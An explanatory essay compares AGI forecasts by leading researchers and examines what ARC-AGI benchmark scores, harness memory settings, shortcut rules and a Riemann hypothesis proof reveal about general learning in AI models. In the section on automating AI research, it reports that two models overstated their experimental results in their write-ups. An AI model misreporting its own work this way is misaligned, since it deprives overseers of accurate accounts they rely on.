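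LeCun argues that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. By his calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes per second, about 10¹⁴ bytes have reached the child's brain. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He proposes a network that learns from video and other sensory input by predicting what will happen next in abstract terms, ignoring details such as the exact movement of each leaf.

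The calculation offers limited support for the case about learning efficiency, because it makes the child a heavy user of data too. It also doesn't account well for blind children, who receive none of this visual input and still learn to talk and reason. They clearly learn a lot about the world through touch and hearing, but these senses provide far fewer bytes per second.

Brockman rejects LeCun's conclusion. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. Astra's ability to operate ordinary software from the screen supports his view, but it doesn't show much about cooking or plumbing, which Chollet's definition also covers. Altman expects robots to have their ChatGPT moment in two or three years.

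LeCun's forecast depends mainly on when someone builds good world models, which he thinks human-level AI requires. He doesn't expect larger LLMs to reach that level. In October 2024 he guessed it would take several years, if not a decade, and said this was no different from Altman's estimate of a few thousand days. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised. In a paper of early 2026, he and his colleagues proposed judging AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure.

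### Marcus and the problem of unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but break down on unfamiliar ones. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic components, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or a computer program. A program that applies the rules of addition can add any two numbers, however unusual.

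In 2025 Gary Marcus emphasized an Apple study in which reasoning models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs but failed at around eight or more. Critics replied that the test partly measured whether models would write out a very long list of moves. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767, and the models had to list every one. Many of the models could easily write a program that solved the puzzle at any size. That December, Marcus was still calling LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

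In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) changed his tone but not his conclusion. He called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, but wrote that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI. He said the key question was how robust the ability would turn out to be, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays.

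Marcus is right that symbols seem to help. But he had long argued that engineers would need to add symbolic machinery, and Astra developed its own notation while working in text. That fits Brockman's claim about text models at least as well as it fits Marcus's argument.

Marcus has been more willing than most critics to bet on dates. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk never accepted. One of his five tests was whether an AI could work as a competent cook in any kitchen, which resembles Chollet's coffee-making robot. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it does, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it doesn't.

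One of the ten tasks, learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. Others include writing long bug-free programs and turning published proofs into a form that computers can check. On the day of the Astra launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten. That was his own count, not a ruling by the bet's panel of judges.

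Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of them require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage needs eight out of ten, so he can't win unless an AI does at least one of these, which hardly any human can do. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AGI in Chollet's sense already existed.

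### Disagreements about words and about facts

When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Much of the argument over Brockman's claim has the same problem. Brockman and Marcus could agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Amodei and Patel disagree in a way that events can settle. In their February conversation, Patel asked about a video editor who spends six months learning an employer's taste. Amodei replied that the kind of system he was forecasting could do that job. If his hunch is right, such a system will exist by early 2029, three years before Patel's even-odds date for AI that learns like an employee. Hassabis and Sutskever also disagree about facts. Both think current models lack something important about human learning,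 but Hassabis expects researchers to supply it by 2029, while Sutskever's range begins in 2030.

| Person | What they mean by AGI | What they think is missing | Date or condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | No fixed threshold; OpenAI's charter says better than people at most valuable work | Little; how memory works is a detail | Now, or with the next model | Sept 2026 |
| Altman | Calls the term poorly defined | Learning overnight from failure (Dec 2025) | Very close; no year | Mid-2026 |
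| Amodei | "Powerful AI", beyond Nobel level in most fields | Perhaps nothing fundamental | 1–3 years as a hunch; 90% within ten | Feb 2026 |
| Hassabis | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs (Jan 2026) | 2–3 years | Oct 2026 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Continual learning | Even odds by 2032; later, 5–10 more years | June and Dec 2025 |
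| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a human | Human-like generalization | 5–20 years | Nov 2025 |
| LeCun | Rejects the term; prefers speed of adaptation | World models from sensory input | When someone builds them; several years to a decade (2024) | Early 2026 |
| Marcus | The versatility of a well-educated adult | Robustness; symbolic components | Bets against 2027 and 2029 | Sept 2026; bets from 2022 and 2024 |

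## What the ARC results show about general learning

Hassabis, Sutskever and Patel all think current models learn less well than people. Yet by November 2026 the leading models were matching people on a test that Chollet's foundation had built to measure learning. Either models have become much better learners, or a system can get a high score without learning well.

### o3 in December 2024

The argument began when OpenAI let the Foundation test an early version of o3 on 100 "semi-private" ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The Foundation does not publish these puzzles, but it must send them to a company's servers to test that company's model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% when it generated six answers per puzzle, which kept the run within a $10,000 limit. With 1,024 answers per puzzle and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o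 had scored 5%.

The post now puts the cost at about $27 a puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the more expensive one, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Chollet and colleagues put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 in 2025. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so all the figures for it are estimates. Chollet's formula doesn't penalize a system for using more compute, but using 172 times the compute to gain 12 percentage points looks more like a long search than like spotting the rule.

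Critics objected mainly that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. In OpenAI's defence, the Foundation publishes those puzzles so that people and machines can learn the format and the core knowledge the test assumes, and every private puzzle has its own rule. But people can do well without such practice, and hundreds of examples also teach a system what kinds of rules the designers tend to invent. The Foundation had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much it had helped.

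Chollet still considered the result a breakthrough. He guessed that o3 used a second model to judge the chains of reasoning it tried. He also noted that o3 failed some very easy puzzles. Even the expensive run missed about 34 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and the Foundation considered the missed puzzles straightforward for people.

The same post reports that a large combination of cheap contest programs could by then solve 81% of the private puzzles. This matters for interpreting o3's result because nobody thought those programs were generally intelligent. A score of about 80% evidently didn't require general intelligence, contrary to what Chollet had told Patel six months earlier.

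OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, but no more than 3% at either setting on the new ARC-AGI-2. Human testers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the two versions of o3 differed, we can't infer from the lower ARC-AGI-1 scores how much the practice puzzles had contributed. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are more informative. That test used the same kind of grids and only made the rules harder, so the scores show that the public o3 could adapt to new puzzles but not to much harder ones.

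### The scores since then

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 took a little over a year. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, at $2.20 a puzzle. The start-up Poetiq scored higher with software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers repeatedly. The software raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from 81 cents to $31 a puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% without such software.

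Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the best models of spring 2026. The table's scores for the November models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model.

The last column shows the harness, meaning the software around a model that sets its tools, keeps its memory between steps and manages its context. The list of results doesn't name the harness, but Astra's score in that list, 99.95%, matches the higher of its two results. The other scores near 100% may therefore also come from harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning.

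| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, public version | Apr 2025 | 3% at most | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | – | 0.4% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
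| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Oct 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 | 94.2% | 99.1% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 | Nov 2026 | 95.8% | 100% | Not stated |

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are far behind on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2 but scores 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Open weights can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's small closed model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores only 2.8% on the games.

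GPT-5.6 Sol also scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (92.5%) than on the games (7.8%). If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn, we would expect a higher score on the games. But part of the gap came from how the Foundation ran the games.

### Astra and the harness question

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the Foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

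OpenAI turned on two features of its service: one keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The Foundation then tested Astra with both harnesses. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098. With the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's two features, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

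Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the standard harness. A model on that setting should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a continuous, well-summarised record of the game.

There is a good case for counting this memory as part of the intelligence. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would test a human player by wiping her memory after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. His formula supports this distinction because it would count as priors any ideas about the games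 that engineers put into a harness.

The case against is that choosing what to remember is part of learning. The standard harness gives the model everything it needs and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. A new employee who forgot her reasoning every few minutes might manage with good notes, but Astra's notes were evidently not good enough in over a third of the test. Using the same harness for every company's models also makes them easier to compare.

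Chollet's definition of AGI applies to whole systems, and OpenAI's customers can use these memory features for any task, so the 99.9% score is the better guide to whether Astra, as sold, can learn games of this kind. The 62.7% score is better for measuring progress from one model to the next.

The number of moves is stronger evidence of efficient learning than either score. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. That baseline is the median for people who finished the level. A system that learned by trying everything would have needed many more moves than Astra did.

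However, thinking time doesn't count as a move. Chollet put the cost at roughly $360 a game, according to Latent Space, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In a game called s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, it recorded their lengths, the coordinates of the controls and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate experiment, it could also write and run code. Playing tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like learning a game's rules and building on them, though the human testers had no such tools.

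### Training for the test

Practice on ARC-style puzzles can raise a model's score on the private puzzles, and the Foundation believes this happened on the first two tests. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this knowledge overfitting but could not measure how large the effect was.

Leaked test tasks are a separate risk. The ARC Prize Foundation requires companies to keep no data from its semi-private tasks, but accepts that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a shrinking gap can be a sign of a leak. This check is better at detecting leaks than at detecting practice on similar tasks, which could raise both scores together.

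The best evidence from 2026 on whether ARC gains reflect general learning came from Claude Opus 5. When it raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

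Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on games of a particular genre. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains. Taken together, their points make it likely that Opus 5 became a somewhat better learner and that the ARC score overstated the improvement.

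The evidence on Astra is similarly mixed. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard harness was eight times Sol's. A better learner need not do better at work it already knows, but one might have expected a jump that large to show up somewhere in the index. But the research group Epoch AI found that Astra set records in mathematics, continual learning and game puzzles. Even Sol had completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended, though that data could have included plenty about the first game in the series.

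CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has a low score but may be a purer example of the efficient learning Chollet wants. It has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no earlier training. It trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its designers built in some assumptions about grids, but almost all its other information comes from about three examples per puzzle. A frontier model scores nearly five times as high after training on a large part of the internet.

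### Intended rules and shortcuts

A system can also reach the right answer using the wrong rule. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the highest shape in the grid, and in every example that shape's colour also has the largest number. A model that receives the colours as numbers might keep the shape with the largest number instead. This might also give the right answer on the test grid, but the model has not understood the puzzle.

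Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who also sits on the panel that reviews the Foundation's methods, looked for such shortcuts with her group. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), they tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". They asked the models for an answer and a rule in plain English, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that worked for another reason and those that were wrong.

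The best o3 runs got about three quarters of the answers right, roughly the same as people, but o3's rules captured the intended idea much less often. When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy fell sharply, though many of the rules they stated were still right. So a score can overstate or understate what a model has understood.

Newer models have far outscored these three on ARC, but higher accuracy doesn't show that they have stopped taking shortcuts. ARC-AGI-3 makes shortcuts riskier, because a player has to act on the rule it has inferred over several levels, and a false rule usually wastes moves.

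Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, tests understanding by renaming things. In Blocksworld, a classic exercise, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. His group's "mystery" version keeps the logic but replaces the words, so that picking up a block might become "attack". Renaming doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the normal problems and almost none of the renamed ones, which suggests that it relied heavily on familiar wording.

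Later models have largely overtaken that result. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved only about 24% of longer problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. A year later, Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a leading planning program, and roughly a quarter fewer when they scrambled the names. Astra's success in games without words makes it hard to argue that the best models still depend on familiar names, although names may help.

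Kambhampati's work on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer, has held up better. His group trained small networks to solve mazes, some with the correct search steps for each maze and others with steps from unrelated mazes. Both kinds solved about half of the new mazes. Networks trained without any steps did much worse, so the steps helped even when they came from the wrong maze.

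This is a reason for caution about Astra's impressive notes, which may reflect less understanding than they appear to. But small networks trained on mazes are very different from Astra, and in the standard harness the notes were its main way to carry a plan from one move to the next. It is therefore reasonable to think that the notes contributed to its performance.

### A proof and a failed invention

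Nobody can memorise the proof of an unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach himself until the model overtook him near the end. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

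By Chollet's measure, this task had high generalization difficulty, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only retrieve what they have stored. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* still described machines that adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. The Foundation could still defend that claim because it is about efficiency. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it, so the result shows little about how efficiently Claude learned.

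*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5, which had scored 89.2%, on a task where failed attempts were expensive. They were asked to invent a method of training AI models as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

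Machine learning has a huge literature, and an experiment shows whether a method works, so both models had the knowledge and feedback that the Foundation says they need. The most likely reason for the contrast with the Riemann proof is that a computer can check a step in a proof quickly and cheaply and then try again, while each new training method takes time and money to test. Someone who can run only a few dozen experiments has to learn a lot from each, which is much closer to what Chollet means by intelligence.

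Still, Epoch AI's result covers one method and two models that came out before Astra. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. Epoch AI also compared the models with specialists, and most people would have achieved nothing.
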